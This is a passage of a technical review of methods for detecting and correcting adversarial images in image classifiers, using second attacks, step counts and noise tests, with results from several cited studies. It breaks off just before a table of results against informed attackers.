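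These results describe averages rather than individual images. Worzyk and Kramer concluded that a suitable threshold should exist, but they did not set one or report how many adversarial images it would detect.

### Measuring the change in the output instead

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Detection by Attack*, developed a similar method for images and texts. They call the second attack an undercover attack because it appears to attack the classifier but defends it. Their detector measures how much the second attack changes the softmax probabilities, whereas Worzyk and Kramer measured how much it changed the pixels.

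A second attack can move two images different distances and still change their output probabilities by the same amount. Suppose two images in a two-class problem both have a margin of 4, but one is 0.05 from the boundary and the other is 0.5 from it. An attack that stops exactly on the boundary changes both outputs from (0.982, 0.018) to (0.5, 0.5), although it moves the second image ten times as far. To tell these images apart by their probabilities, the detector would have to move both by the same small amount, which would change the closer image's output much more.

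The undercover method also requires more preparation. According to Zhou and colleagues' published code, the engineer first trains the classifier with adversarial images added to its training data, then trains a small neural network to decide whether an incoming image is adversarial. Someone who has to protect a classifier without retraining it cannot follow this procedure.

Zhou and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 95.66 per cent against attackers who did not know about the detector. Attackers who knew about it succeeded 2.10 per cent of the time. The retraining may partly explain that resistance, since it is a form of adversarial training.

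### Why the score works on Carlini-Wagner images

These studies showed by experiment that a second attack often needs a smaller change. Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, proved that for one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack this has to happen, provided that certain conditions hold. In their version, the attacker starts from a genuine image x₀ with label t and minimises

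F(x) = ‖x − x₀‖² + a · f(x)

f(x) = max(Zₜ(x) − highest other score, 0)

The first term is the squared L2 size of the perturbation. The second is the margin of the original class multiplied by a constant a, called the penalty, and it becomes zero once another class scores higher than the original class.

A one-dimensional example shows where this attack ends. Suppose x₀ = 0, the boundary is at 1, and the margin before the boundary is 2(1 − x). With a = 5, the slope of F before the boundary is 2x − 10, which is negative, so the attack moves towards 1. Past the boundary, only x² remains and its slope is positive, so the attack moves back towards 1. It can settle only at the boundary. With a = 0.5, the slope before the boundary is 2x − 1, so the attack stops at 0.5 without changing the label. The penalty therefore has to be large enough for the attack to reach the boundary.

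The same reasoning applies to a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of images into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with class scores that are linear within each one. Using an existing theorem about gradient methods, Rottmann and colleagues showed that the attack converges to a stationary point, where, to a first approximation, no small move lowers F. A stationary point can't lie inside the wrong class, because the penalty is zero there and moving back towards x₀ always lowers F. So if the attack succeeds, it converges to a point on the decision boundary, though not necessarily the one nearest to the original image.

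Suppose the attacker stops at most ε from that boundary point, x*. The second attack starts where the first one stopped, and Rottmann and colleagues proved that it never gets more than 3ε from x* if its steps are small enough.

To see why, suppose the second attack has reached a point between 2ε and 3ε from x*. Part of its next step moves the image back towards its starting point, which is close to x*. The rest lowers the margin of the wrong class. In each linear region that touches x*, this margin falls to zero at x*, so lowering it also moves the image closer to x*. The step therefore reduces the distance to x*, and a single step is too short to cross the zone between 2ε and 3ε.

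The second attack starts within ε of x* and ends within 3ε of it, so it moves the image by at most 4ε. As the first attack runs longer, ε shrinks towards zero, and so does the score r for the adversarial image. The first attack does not move genuine images, and practically none of them lie exactly on a boundary, so the distance the second attack has to move them stays above zero.

The AUROC therefore tends to 1. Suppose 1 per cent of genuine images lie within 0.01 of the boundary. Once the first attack has run long enough that every adversarial image has a score below 0.01, the AUROC is at least 0.99. Further steps push the adversarial scores below those of even more genuine images. An attacker who runs the attack longer to get a less visible perturbation therefore makes the image easier to detect. The proof does not give the number of steps needed to reach a particular AUROC.

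### Where the assumptions fail

The proof applies to the L2 norm and to ReLU networks. Many recent image classifiers use smooth functions such as GELU instead of ReLU, so their class scores are not exactly linear in any region. The detection score may still work on these classifiers, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The attacker must also set κ to zero, because with a higher value the attack goes past the decision boundary instead of converging to it. Rottmann and colleagues left higher values for future work but expected some trace of the attack to remain detectable.

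The network's linear regions must also meet three conditions. The regions that touch x* must together cover every point within 3ε of it, the margin must have a non-zero gradient in each of them, and no border between regions may coincide with the decision boundary. Rottmann and colleagues expect the gradient and border conditions to hold for almost any normally trained network. The coverage condition is harder to judge, because a large network has very many regions and the first attack may stop before it is close enough to x*.

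The second attack also needs suitable settings, which a detector can't compute for a large network. If c and C are the smallest and largest gradients of the margin in the regions that touch the boundary, the penalty has to be about 8ε/c, and the step size must stay below

1 / (16 (1 + C/c)²)

If the largest gradient is ten times the smallest, the step size has to be below about 0.0005. Rottmann and colleagues used 0.01 as the initial step size in their CIFAR-10 experiments and let the attack search for the penalty. They do not claim that the detector can withstand an informed attacker.

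### Tests on points and photographs

Rottmann and colleagues first tested the theory on a problem small enough to check. The data were points in a plane that formed two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They trained a ReLU network with eight hidden units on 2,000 points and tested it on 300, where its accuracy was 93.3 per cent. They mapped the network's linear regions on a fine grid, so they could find x* and calculate the settings the proof requires.

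They split the test points into two equal groups. They attacked one group once, to measure the distances for genuine inputs, and the other group twice. No point therefore appeared in both its genuine and its adversarial form. With up to 2,048 steps of the first attack, the AUROC reached 1. The second attack always stayed within 3ε of x*, even for points where the nearby linear regions did not cover the required area.

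On CIFAR-10, where they could not check the assumptions, separation also improved as the first attack took more steps. They then ran a larger test with default settings and 1,000 steps for each attack, using versions of Carlini-Wagner for the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. Each group contained 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 1,000 for L-infinity, and 500 ImageNet photographs. The AUROCs were:

| Dataset and second attack | First attack L0 | First attack L2 | First attack L-infinity |
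|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 0.919 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.913 | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.892 | 0.968 | 0.963 |
| ImageNet, L0 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.968 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 0.963 | 0.946 | 0.956 |

Every combination separated the groups well, including those with norms that the proof does not cover. Someone using the detector does not need to know which norm the attacker used. But all the first attacks were versions of Carlini-Wagner, so the table gives no information about FGSM, BIM or other attacks that do not minimise the perturbation.

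The best norm for detection is less clear. The headings above follow those of the published table, and under them L0 is the best second attack in every column. In the accompanying text, the columns are instead the norm used for detection, and L2 is the recommended choice, partly because it was the quickest to compute. The two readings agree when both attacks use the same norm, where L2 did best on CIFAR-10, at 0.991, and L0 on ImageNet, at 0.987.

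The high AUROCs still allow a fair number of false alarms. With a threshold that favoured detection over avoiding false positives, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Norm of both attacks | Adversarial images flagged | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 94.5% | 15.2% |
| L2 | 96.3% | 4.2% |
| L-infinity | 98.4% | 16.3% |

For L2, these percentages correspond to 183 missed attacks and 208 false alarms. The paper's text instead gives 56 and 16, which do not match its table. Rottmann and colleagues appear to have chosen the threshold on the same images they used to measure the results, so new images would probably produce somewhat more errors.

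At its best threshold, the L2 detector was correct for 96.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. Rottmann and colleagues compare this with published accuracies of 91.6 per cent for the noise test of Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann and 97.9 per cent for the undercover attack, both against L2 Carlini-Wagner attacks. The studies used different test conditions, so differences this small do not reliably rank the methods. The L2 detector also takes more computation, because it runs a thousand Carlini-Wagner steps per image, while BIM step counting can stop after a few dozen steps.

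### Returning to the original label

A second attack often restores the label the image had before the first attack. With only two classes it must, but with ten or a thousand the image could end up in another wrong class.

Rottmann and colleagues found that a second attack almost always returned an image to its original class after an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack. When both attacks used the same norm, between 99.5 and 99.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 images returned. On ImageNet, the return rate was 97.2 per cent for L2, 97.6 per cent for L-infinity and 100 per cent for L0. Making the first L2 attack on CIFAR-10 targeted reduced the return rate from 99.94 to 73.32 per cent, although targeted attacks were easier to detect. The target class may border several other classes, and the original class is not necessarily the nearest.

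The result also depends on how far past the boundary the first attack went. Worzyk and Kramer measured the following percentages of MNIST digits that returned to their original class:

| Second attack | After BIM | After Carlini-Wagner | After FGSM | After JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 22.1 | 99.6 | 97.4 | 74.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 19.5 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 70.8 |
| BIM | 20.5 | 99.5 | 91.9 | 79.3 |
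| JSMA | 10.6 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 12.0 |

Second attacks seldom returned BIM images to their original class. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, fewer than 1 per cent returned, averaged over the second attacks. JSMA worked poorly as a second attack, whichever attack had produced the image. It returned close to one in nine digits to their original class, which is what we would expect if it moved each digit to one of the nine other classes regardless of the original. JSMA moves an image towards a chosen target class, and the detector has no information about which target is correct.

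### Correcting labels on purpose

Rejecting an adversarial image is not always enough, because a self-driving car that detects tampering with a stop sign still has to decide whether to stop. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) therefore used a second attack to recover the original label. Their method assumes that a detector has already flagged the image. It attacks the image until the label changes and returns the new label. It requires no training, no knowledge of the correct label and no limit on the size of the second perturbation.

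They tried three untargeted second attacks. One was FGSM with a line search, which computes the gradient once and moves the image along that direction in small increments, up to 1,000 times. The others were BIM and DeepFool. They tested each on 1,000 images for every combination of three datasets and seven first attacks, using only images that the network had classified correctly until the attack succeeded. With FGSM as the second attack, the percentages of labels recovered were:

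| First attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9 | 99.2 | 92.6 |
| BIM | 99.9 | 100 | 99.1 |
| DeepFool | 97.8 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100 | 100 | 99.4 |
| JSMA | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Local Search | 93.8 | 91.1 | 98.1 |
| HopSkipJump | 100 | 100 | 99.7 |

Local Search and HopSkipJump are query-based attacks. HopSkipJump estimates the direction of the boundary from the predicted labels alone, and its images are as easy to correct as those of attacks that use gradients. BIM and DeepFool gave similar results as second attacks, and every combination recovered at least 91 per cent of labels.

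The BIM results of Morimoto and colleagues differ sharply from those of Worzyk and Kramer, perhaps because the first BIM attack left the images almost on the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, that attack changed the images by an average L2 distance of 0.270, while a second BIM attack needed only 0.0008 to change the label back, about 340 times less. The high recovery rates apply to images this close to the boundary and would probably not hold for an attack that continues after the label changes.

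A second attack can return an image to its original class without reversing the first attack. Morimoto and colleagues compared the direction of the second perturbation with the exact reverse of the first using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. With DeepFool as the second attack on CIFAR-10, the average was 0.978 for Carlini-Wagner images and 0.008 for Local Search images. DeepFool still returned more than 91 per cent of the Local Search images to their original class. The researchers suggest that such an image may lie in a small bulge of the wrong class that extends into the original class, so that moving it in many different directions would restore its original class.

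An experiment with random noise supports this explanation. Morimoto and colleagues made 25 noisy copies of each image and took the most common label. If the boundary nearby were flat, about half the copies of an image beside it should cross back, so a majority vote should succeed only about half the time. On CIFAR-10, with noise of L2 size 1, the vote recovered 81.8 per cent of labels after Carlini-Wagner attacks. But it recovered at most 17 per cent after Local Search. Its success also depended heavily on the noise level, and at size 10 the Carlini-Wagner figure fell to 14.9 per cent.

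Morimoto and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one by Kao and colleagues, which used explanation tools to find the parts of an image that influenced the prediction, then altered or removed them. On CIFAR-10, the earlier method recovered 58.1 per cent of labels after FGSM and 93.6 per cent after Carlini-Wagner, while the second attack recovered at least 99 per cent in both cases. Morimoto and colleagues took the earlier figures from the published paper, so the images and trained networks differed, but this is unlikely to explain the gap of 40 percentage points after FGSM.

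### Targeted attacks

To make recovery harder, Morimoto and colleagues used targeted first attacks. They ranked the classes by the probability that the network gave them for the original image, then aimed the attack at the second, third, fourth or fifth. With DeepFool as the second attack on CIFAR-10, the percentages of labels recovered were:

| First attack | Aimed at 2nd class | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
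|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.6 | 27.1 | 15.3 | 12.2 |
| BIM | 99.4 | 93.6 | 90.1 | 84.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.7 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 84.5 |
| JSMA | 99.5 | 89.1 | 82.3 | 75.8 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.2 | 92.0 | 88.2 | 82.8 |

The second most likely class usually borders the original one, so crossing the nearest boundary tends to restore the correct label. A less likely class may have a third class between it and the original, and the second attack can end there. Even when the target and original classes share a border, the second attack may move toward a different border. Morimoto and colleagues found examples of both failures when they plotted the images in two dimensions.

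FGSM did much worse because it reaches a distant target in one large step. Its average perturbation on CIFAR-10 grew from 1.06 for the second class to 9.18 for the fifth, while BIM's grew only from 0.27 to 0.44. The experiment stopped at the fifth class, but ImageNet has 1,000, so an attacker could choose targets much further down the list.

### The effect of false alarms

False alarms are harmful here, as they are with label reversal in two-class detectors, because the second attack turns a correctly labelled genuine image into an adversarial one.

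Morimoto and colleagues measured this by combining their method with the z-score detector of Zhao and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with BIM step counts for detection and DeepFool for recovery, the percentages were:

| Images | Correct decision by the detector | Correct final label |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.2 | 63.9 |
| BIM | 99.7 | 98.9 |
| JSMA | 95.6 | 93.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Genuine | 86.6 | 86.6 |

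On average, the combination gave the correct label for 89.0 per cent of adversarial images, but it also replaced the correct label on 13.4 per cent of genuine ones. If 100 images in a stream of 10,000 are adversarial, it corrects about 89 labels and introduces about 1,330 errors. At these rates, it corrects more errors than it introduces only when more than about 13 per cent of images are adversarial.

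## Deciding whether few steps or many steps are suspicious

Researchers disagree about whether few or many steps are suspicious. Zhao and colleagues flag an image when a second attack changes its label in unusually few steps, while Yu and colleagues run a similar attack and flag an image when changing its label takes unusually many.

Their reasons also seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues argue that training places genuine images well inside their class, far from the decision boundary. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that nearly every natural image lies close to a boundary in high-dimensional spaces. If so, an image whose classification is hard to flip is unlikely to be natural.

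Few steps and many steps can both be suspicious, because they point to different attacks. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary leaves the image with a smaller margin than genuine images usually have, so the label flips back in few steps. An attack that continues further into the wrong class can leave a larger margin than usual, so the label takes many steps to flip.

### A worked example

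Take a classifier with two classes, and suppose that each step of the second attack lowers the margin by 0.5. The step count is then the margin divided by 0.5, rounded up:

| Image | Margin | Entropy (nats) | Steps to flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph | 4.2 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Adversarial, minimum distortion | 0.1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Adversarial, high confidence | 20.2 | 0.00000004 | 41 |

A detector that flags counts of 5 or fewer catches only the second image, and one that flags counts above 20 catches only the third. Using both limits catches both images, but an attacker who leaves a margin of about 4 gets a count of 8 or 9, like the genuine photograph.

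Zhao and colleagues' experiment with κ, which roughly sets the margin of a Carlini-Wagner image, fits this picture well. The average step counts were:

| κ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 20.3 | 17.2 |
| 6 | 31.3 | 24.5 |

The number of steps rises almost linearly with the margin. Each extra unit of margin took about 5 more steps on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10, so one step lowered the margin by about 0.2 on MNIST and 0.26 on CIFAR-10.

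If the MNIST line continued to κ = 20, adversarial images made at that margin would need about 100 steps. The detector that flags low counts caught about 97 per cent of them, which suggests that most genuine digits needed more steps than that. A margin of 20 is therefore very large in the worked example but small for that MNIST network. An operator has to measure how many steps genuine images need on the classifier in use before calling any count high or low.

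### What sets the baseline

For BIM with a step size of α, we can estimate how much one step lowers the margin. If G is the sum, over all pixel values, of how steeply the margin changes with each one, then a step lowers the margin by about αG, and

K ≈ margin / (αG)

With α = 0.005 and G = 100, each step lowers the margin by 0.5, as in the example.

The step count can separate images with the same entropy only because G varies between images. If every image had the same G, the count in a two-class problem would improve on entropy only by giving a finer scale for very confident predictions.

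The scale of the class scores affects entropy but not the number of attack steps needed to flip the label. Suppose an engineer doubles every class score. The genuine photograph's margin rises from 4.2 to 8.4 and its entropy falls from 0.08 to 0.002. But each step now lowers the margin by 1 instead of 0.5, so the label still flips in 9 steps. The engineer would have to change an entropy threshold but could keep the same step threshold.

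Image size also matters, because G adds up the slopes of all the pixel values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so if the average slope per value were the same, one BIM step would lower its margin 49 times as much. In practice the slopes differ, but larger images did need fewer steps in the averages that Zhao and colleagues measured for genuine images: 148 on MNIST, 65 on CIFAR-10 and only 4 on ImageNet. A count of 16 would therefore be low for MNIST or CIFAR-10 but high for ImageNet.

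This also helps to explain why the two groups prefer opposite rules. When genuine images flip after about 4 steps, an adversarial image beside the boundary can flip only a few steps sooner, while one deep in the wrong class can take many more steps. When genuine images need 65 steps, an adversarial image beside the boundary can flip many steps sooner. Yu and colleagues note that genuine CIFAR-10 images lie comparatively far from the boundary, and they advise using their detector only where genuine images are close to a boundary and stable under noise.

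### Where real networks depart from the straight line

Very confident predictions can distort the step count. In a two-class problem, the gradient of the loss −ln p is the gradient of the margin multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the predicted class. This factor is 0.015 at a margin of 4.2 but 0.0000000017 at a margin of 20.2. An attack that moves in proportion to the gradient would move an image with the larger margin almost nine million times less per step. The step count would then depend mostly on how saturated the probabilities were and hardly at all on the distance to the boundary.

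On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues found that the classifier was so confident about genuine images that the gradient of the loss was tiny. Untargeted attacks therefore took far too many steps on these images, which made the untargeted count useless for detection. BIM largely avoids this problem because it uses only the sign of the gradient, which doesn't depend on the gradient's size unless it is rounded to zero. A targeted attack also avoids it, since the loss for a class with almost no probability has a large gradient. Another option is for the second attack to lower the margin directly instead of raising the loss.

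An image can have a large margin and still be close to the boundary. In the experiment with κ, Zhao and colleagues also estimated the distance to the boundary with the CLEVER score. As κ increased from 2 to 6 on MNIST, the step count tripled but the estimated distance rose only from 0.11 to 0.14. A steep region near the image could keep the estimate low even as the margin grew.

Noise provides further evidence of this. Yu and colleagues report that when targeted attacks on ImageNet aim for complete certainty in the target class, the saturated probabilities make the noise score Δ larger. If the straight-line picture were exact, noise would hardly affect an image with a very large margin. The region that the classifier assigns to the wrong class is probably narrow around such an image, so noise pushes the image out of it and nearly all the probability moves to other classes.

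To avoid this, their simulated attacker tried to reproduce the original image's probabilities with those of the correct class and the target class swapped. Swapping two probabilities leaves the entropy unchanged, so an entropy test could not detect an attack that reached this goal exactly. The number of steps needed to reach a randomly chosen class did not separate the resulting images from genuine ones either, but the noise score did.

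The gradient can also change direction from step to step, because the class scores are nonlinear functions of the image. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, ran six BIM steps from each image and compared the gradients of the class scores at the points along the way. The gradients pointed in more similar directions when the image had already gone through PGD or a related attack than when it was genuine. The difference grew with the size of that earlier attack.

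When the gradient keeps changing direction, later steps partly undo earlier ones and the label takes longer to flip. Genuine images may therefore need more steps than expected from their margins, and PGD images fewer, which would weaken a rule that flags high counts. The effect may be small, however. Zhou and Patel's six steps normally lowered the probability of the least likely class. For an attacked image, this was often the true class, so the steps continued the first attack. The difference between genuine and adversarial images was weakest when the steps instead lowered the probability of the predicted class, as a detector's second attack does.

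Zhou and Patel used gradient consistency alone as a detector, with 50 genuine training images for each network and copies of them attacked with BIM. With a perturbation limit of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, it caught between 79 and 98 per cent of BIM images on three networks and flagged at most 1.4 per cent of genuine ones. At a limit of 2, it caught at most 4 per cent of BIM images. A version that was not given the limit caught only 1 to 2 per cent of Carlini-Wagner images. The detector therefore works best on the large iterated attacks that a rule based on low step counts is likely to miss. But it needs the gradient of every class score, which takes 1,000 backward passes at each point for an ImageNet classifier.

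### How training changes the count

Adversarial training makes genuine images harder to flip. Two recent studies show how much this affects step counts, although neither tests detection. They attacked correctly classified genuine images but did not run a second attack on adversarial images.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained three versions of a small network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST. One was trained normally and the other two adversarially, with perturbation limits of 0.1 and 0.2 on the 0–1 pixel scale. Durgule then ran 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 images per version and recorded the step at which each image's predicted label first changed. The attack started from a random point within its perturbation limit of 0.1 and used a step size of 0.025.

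On the standard network, the counts peaked sharply at the first step. On the network trained with a limit of 0.1, some images changed label early and others kept their label for many steps. On the network trained with a limit of 0.2, many images kept their label for all 20 steps.

Durgule separately measured how many of the 10,000 test images each network still classified correctly after the strongest of three PGD runs:

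| Training | No attack | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule concludes that step counts clearly separate the two adversarially trained networks, while the average loss during the attack does not. The claim about step counts is hard to accept for the attack with a limit of 0.1, because about 85 per cent of correctly classified images survived it on one network and 89 per cent on the other (accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without one). Most images on both networks should therefore have reached the cap of 20 steps. The difference between standard and adversarial training is much clearer.

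*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports PGD tests on larger networks, using 12 adversarially robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On the 0–255 scale, the perturbation limit was 8 for the CIFAR datasets and 4 for ImageNet. The step size was a quarter of the limit. The attack ran for at most 1,000 steps and stopped early if the label changed or the image entered a cycle.

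When the attack changed the label, it took a median of 3 steps on eleven of the twelve robust models and 2 on the other. An undefended ImageNet network also had a median of 3 steps with the same limit and step size. The important difference was how many images flipped. The accuracies before and after the attack imply that 50 to 83 per cent of correctly classified images never flipped on the robust models, whereas PGD can often flip nearly all images on an undefended one.

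A detector that recorded only the median step count for flipped images would therefore miss the main effect of adversarial training. It should record "did not flip" as a separate result, because an image whose label has not changed after 1,000 steps does not have a count of 1,000.

On these robust models, a rule that flags images that resist the attack would flag at least half of the correctly classified genuine images. A rule that flags images that flip in few steps should work better, if the adversarial images still lie close to the decision boundary.

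### Choosing the step size and the cap

The step sizes in both studies suit robustness tests, which measure only whether the label changes, but they are too coarse for a detector. With steps of a quarter of the limit, a pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit after four steps. Most counts then fall between 1 and 4, and on Durgule's standard network nearly every genuine image got the lowest possible count, so no adversarial image could get a lower one.

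The remedy is to shrink the step until the counts for genuine images spread over a useful range. In the straight-line picture, an image that flips on the third step needs between 21 and 30 steps if the step is ten times smaller. For the ImageNet networks, the smaller step is 0.1 on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.0004 on the 0–1 scale. An engineer can try this value on a sample of genuine images and adjust it until the median count is about 30. The smaller step takes about ten times as much computation.

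The perturbation limit has to grow with the cap on steps. A limit of at least α times the cap never restricts the attack, so with a step of 0.0004 and a cap of 300, the limit should be at least 0.12. If the engineer kept the original ImageNet limit of 4/255, or about 0.016, pixels could reach it after 40 steps, and raising the cap further might only give the attack more time to cycle. On eight of the twelve robust models, the median image that resisted had entered a cycle within 33 to 88 steps.

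If the detector also flags high step counts, the cap on steps must be above the upper threshold, and nearly all genuine images must flip before the cap. For example, if the operator accepts false alarms from the upper threshold on 2.5 per cent of genuine images, at least 97.5 per cent of genuine images must flip before the cap, because the detector cannot rank those that don't.

The second attack should also start from the unmodified incoming image. Durgule's random start could move a pixel by up to 0.1, four times the length of a step, before the count began. A random start makes sense when testing robustness, but in a detector it adds randomness to the count and could move an image across a nearby boundary before the first step. The engineer should measure the step counts for genuine images again after any retraining, even if the classifier's accuracy has barely changed.

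### Expected readings for each attack family

The table below compares adversarial and genuine images on the same classifier, assuming standard training and an attacker who does not know about the detector. M marks readings that researchers have measured, and I marks readings inferred from where the attack leaves the image.

The measured entropies come mainly from Pang et al., Ma et al., and Zhang et al., and the step counts from Zhao et al. Most of the measured noise responses come from feature squeezing rather than random noise, so they are only a rough guide to Δ. The step counts are for untargeted second attacks when the attack method allows it.

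| First attack | Entropy | Response to noise or filtering | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step (FGSM) | No consistent direction (M) | Weak if the perturbation is large (M) | Low, but with much overlap on a weak classifier (M) |
| Iterated, stops when the label changes (BIM-a) | High (I) | Strong (I) | Low (M) |
| Iterated, runs for a fixed number of steps (BIM-b, PGD) | Usually very low (M) | Strong for small perturbations, weak for large ones (M) | Normal to high (I) |
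| Minimum-distortion (DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0) | High, or close to normal on some classifiers (M) | Strong (M) | Very low (M) |
| Carlini-Wagner with high κ | Very low (M) | Weak (I) | Rises with κ (M), and exceeds genuine counts if κ is high enough (I) |
| Sparse (JSMA) | High (M) | Strong (M) | Low (M) |
| Query-based, labels only (Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump) | High (I) | Strong (I) | Low (I) |
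| Query-based, class scores (Square Attack) | Often high (M) | Strong if the attack stops early (I) | Low if the attack stops early (I) |

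## Combining the noise test with targeted and untargeted step counts

Random noise exposes adversarial images that lie just past a decision boundary, and unusually high step counts expose those deep inside the wrong class. In 2019, Yu and colleagues combined the two tests in one detector. It takes three measurements of each image and flags the image if any of them is too high. The conference version of their paper lists Shengyuan Hu as the first author, so later comparisons usually call the detector "Hu et al."

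### Three readings and one rule

The first reading is the noise score Δ, the total change in the output probabilities when the detector adds Gaussian noise. The other two are step counts. K_t is the number of steps a targeted second attack needs to reach a class that the detector picks at random, and K_u is the number an untargeted second attack needs to reach any other class. For ImageNet, Yu and colleagues used these settings, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

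| Reading | Noise level or step size | Maximum steps | Limit on the change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | σ = 0.1 | – | – |
| K_t | 0.005 | 200 | 0.03 |
| K_u | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.03 |

They chose a noise level that barely affects predictions on genuine images, and settings for K_t that let the second attack succeed on most of those images. K_u needed larger steps and a higher cap because untargeted attacks have tiny gradients when predictions are very confident. Moving every pixel by 0.2 would exceed the limit of 0.03 on the first step, so the attack presumably moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient.

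Here is an invented example with thresholds of 0.5 for Δ, 30 for K_t and 800 for K_u:

| Image | Δ | K_t | K_u | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph | 0.2 | 12 | 300 | Accept |
| Adversarial, just past the boundary | 0.9 | 10 | 5 | Flag, because of Δ |
| Adversarial, deep in the wrong class | 0.05 | 90 | 40 | Flag, because of K_t |
| Adversarial, at a moderate depth | 0.4 | 25 | 10 | Accept |

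A high reading on any one of the three tests is enough to flag an image, so the tests have to share the false alarms an operator can accept, as the two entropy limits do. If each test wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine images, the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent if all three tests flag the same images, and 15 per cent if no two tests flag the same image.

### Why genuine images should pass all three tests

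The detector relies on the assumption that a genuine image resists random noise but is close enough to other classes for an attack to reach one quickly. Yu and colleagues call this combination almost paradoxical. They explain that misclassified regions surround a natural image but take up very little of the space around it, so a gradient-based attack finds them quickly while random noise nearly always misses them.

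An image can withstand random noise and still be flipped by a tiny change to each pixel because it has so many pixels. With σ at 0.1 and a flat boundary 0.23 away, an image keeps its label on 99 per cent of noise draws. But in a colour photograph with about 150,000 values that all matter equally, changing each value by 0.0006 in the right direction is enough to reach the boundary.

To pass the noise test, an attacker has to move the image further into the wrong class. But this tends to take the image away from the boundaries with other classes too, so K_t rises.

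Yu and colleagues measured this trade-off on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When the attacker ignored the detector, Δ separated adversarial images from genuine ones perfectly, while K_t could not distinguish them. When the attacker tried to pass the noise test, Δ fell into the range of genuine images after about 100 attack steps, and K_t began to rise above its normal range at almost the same time. After 400 steps, the middle 40 per cent of K_t values for adversarial images barely overlapped with the middle 40 per cent for genuine ones. The other 60 per cent of each group lay outside these ranges, so a threshold on K_t would still misclassify many images.

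The trade-off makes evasion harder but doesn't rule it out. Genuine images have low values of both Δ and K_t, so an image can pass both tests. Yu and colleagues suggest that an attacker will find this combination of low values hard to imitate, and they support the claim with experiments, not a proof. If some adversarial images also have low values of both, as the fourth image in the example does, the detector's safety depends on how hard such images are to find.

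The first assumption, that genuine images are close to a boundary, may also fail for some classifiers. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Yu and colleagues asked whether it holds for every kind of classifier and requested a discussion of the method's limits. The theory behind the assumption concerns very high-dimensional data, so it gives less reason to expect small images to be close to a boundary.

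### Results when the attacker does not know about the detector

Yu and colleagues took 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, one per class, and 1,000 from the CIFAR-10 test set, 100 per class. For ImageNet they used a pretrained ResNet-101, a 101-layer convolutional network. For CIFAR-10 they trained a VGG-19, an older, 19-layer convolutional network.

For uninformed attackers, they report detection rates on ImageNet only. They compared their detector with feature squeezing. The detection rates were:

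| Detector | False positive rate | PGD, limit 0.03 | Carlini-Wagner, limit 0.03 | PGD, limit 0.1 | Carlini-Wagner, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 5% | 97.6% | 98.1% | 89.6% | 57.0% |
| Combined | 10% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 91.5% | 67.8% |
| Feature squeezing | 5% | 66.9% | 30.4% | 57.2% | 1.4% |
| Feature squeezing | 10% | 75.8% | 33.6% | 67.2% | 2.0% |

The smaller limit, 0.03, is about 8 on the 0–255 scale, a common choice in robustness tests. At this limit, the detector caught about 98 per cent of both kinds of adversarial image while flagging 5 per cent of genuine images. Yu and colleagues say the larger limit often causes visible distortion.

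The detector was weak on Carlini-Wagner images at the larger limit, missing 43 per cent at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Yu and colleagues observe that their Carlini-Wagner attack pushes images much further into the wrong class than PGD does. Carlini-Wagner images with κ = 0 usually lie almost on the boundary, but this attack had a large limit and a loss that rewards a margin. Noise has little effect on images that deep in the wrong class. K_t should catch them, but many evidently passed both tests. The published rates for uninformed attackers cover only the combined detector, so they do not show how many images each test caught.

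Raising the allowed false positive rate from 5 to 10 per cent increased the detection rate for these images by only about 11 percentage points. The readings for these images therefore overlap considerably with those for genuine images, and an operator would have to accept many more false alarms to catch most of them.

### What each test contributes against informed attackers

Yu and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew about all three tests and tried to pass them. They ran targeted versions of PGD and Carlini-Wagner with small, medium and large steps and a perturbation limit of 0.1. With each test, and the combination, set to flag 20 per cent of genuine images, the percentages of adversarial ImageNet images detected were:

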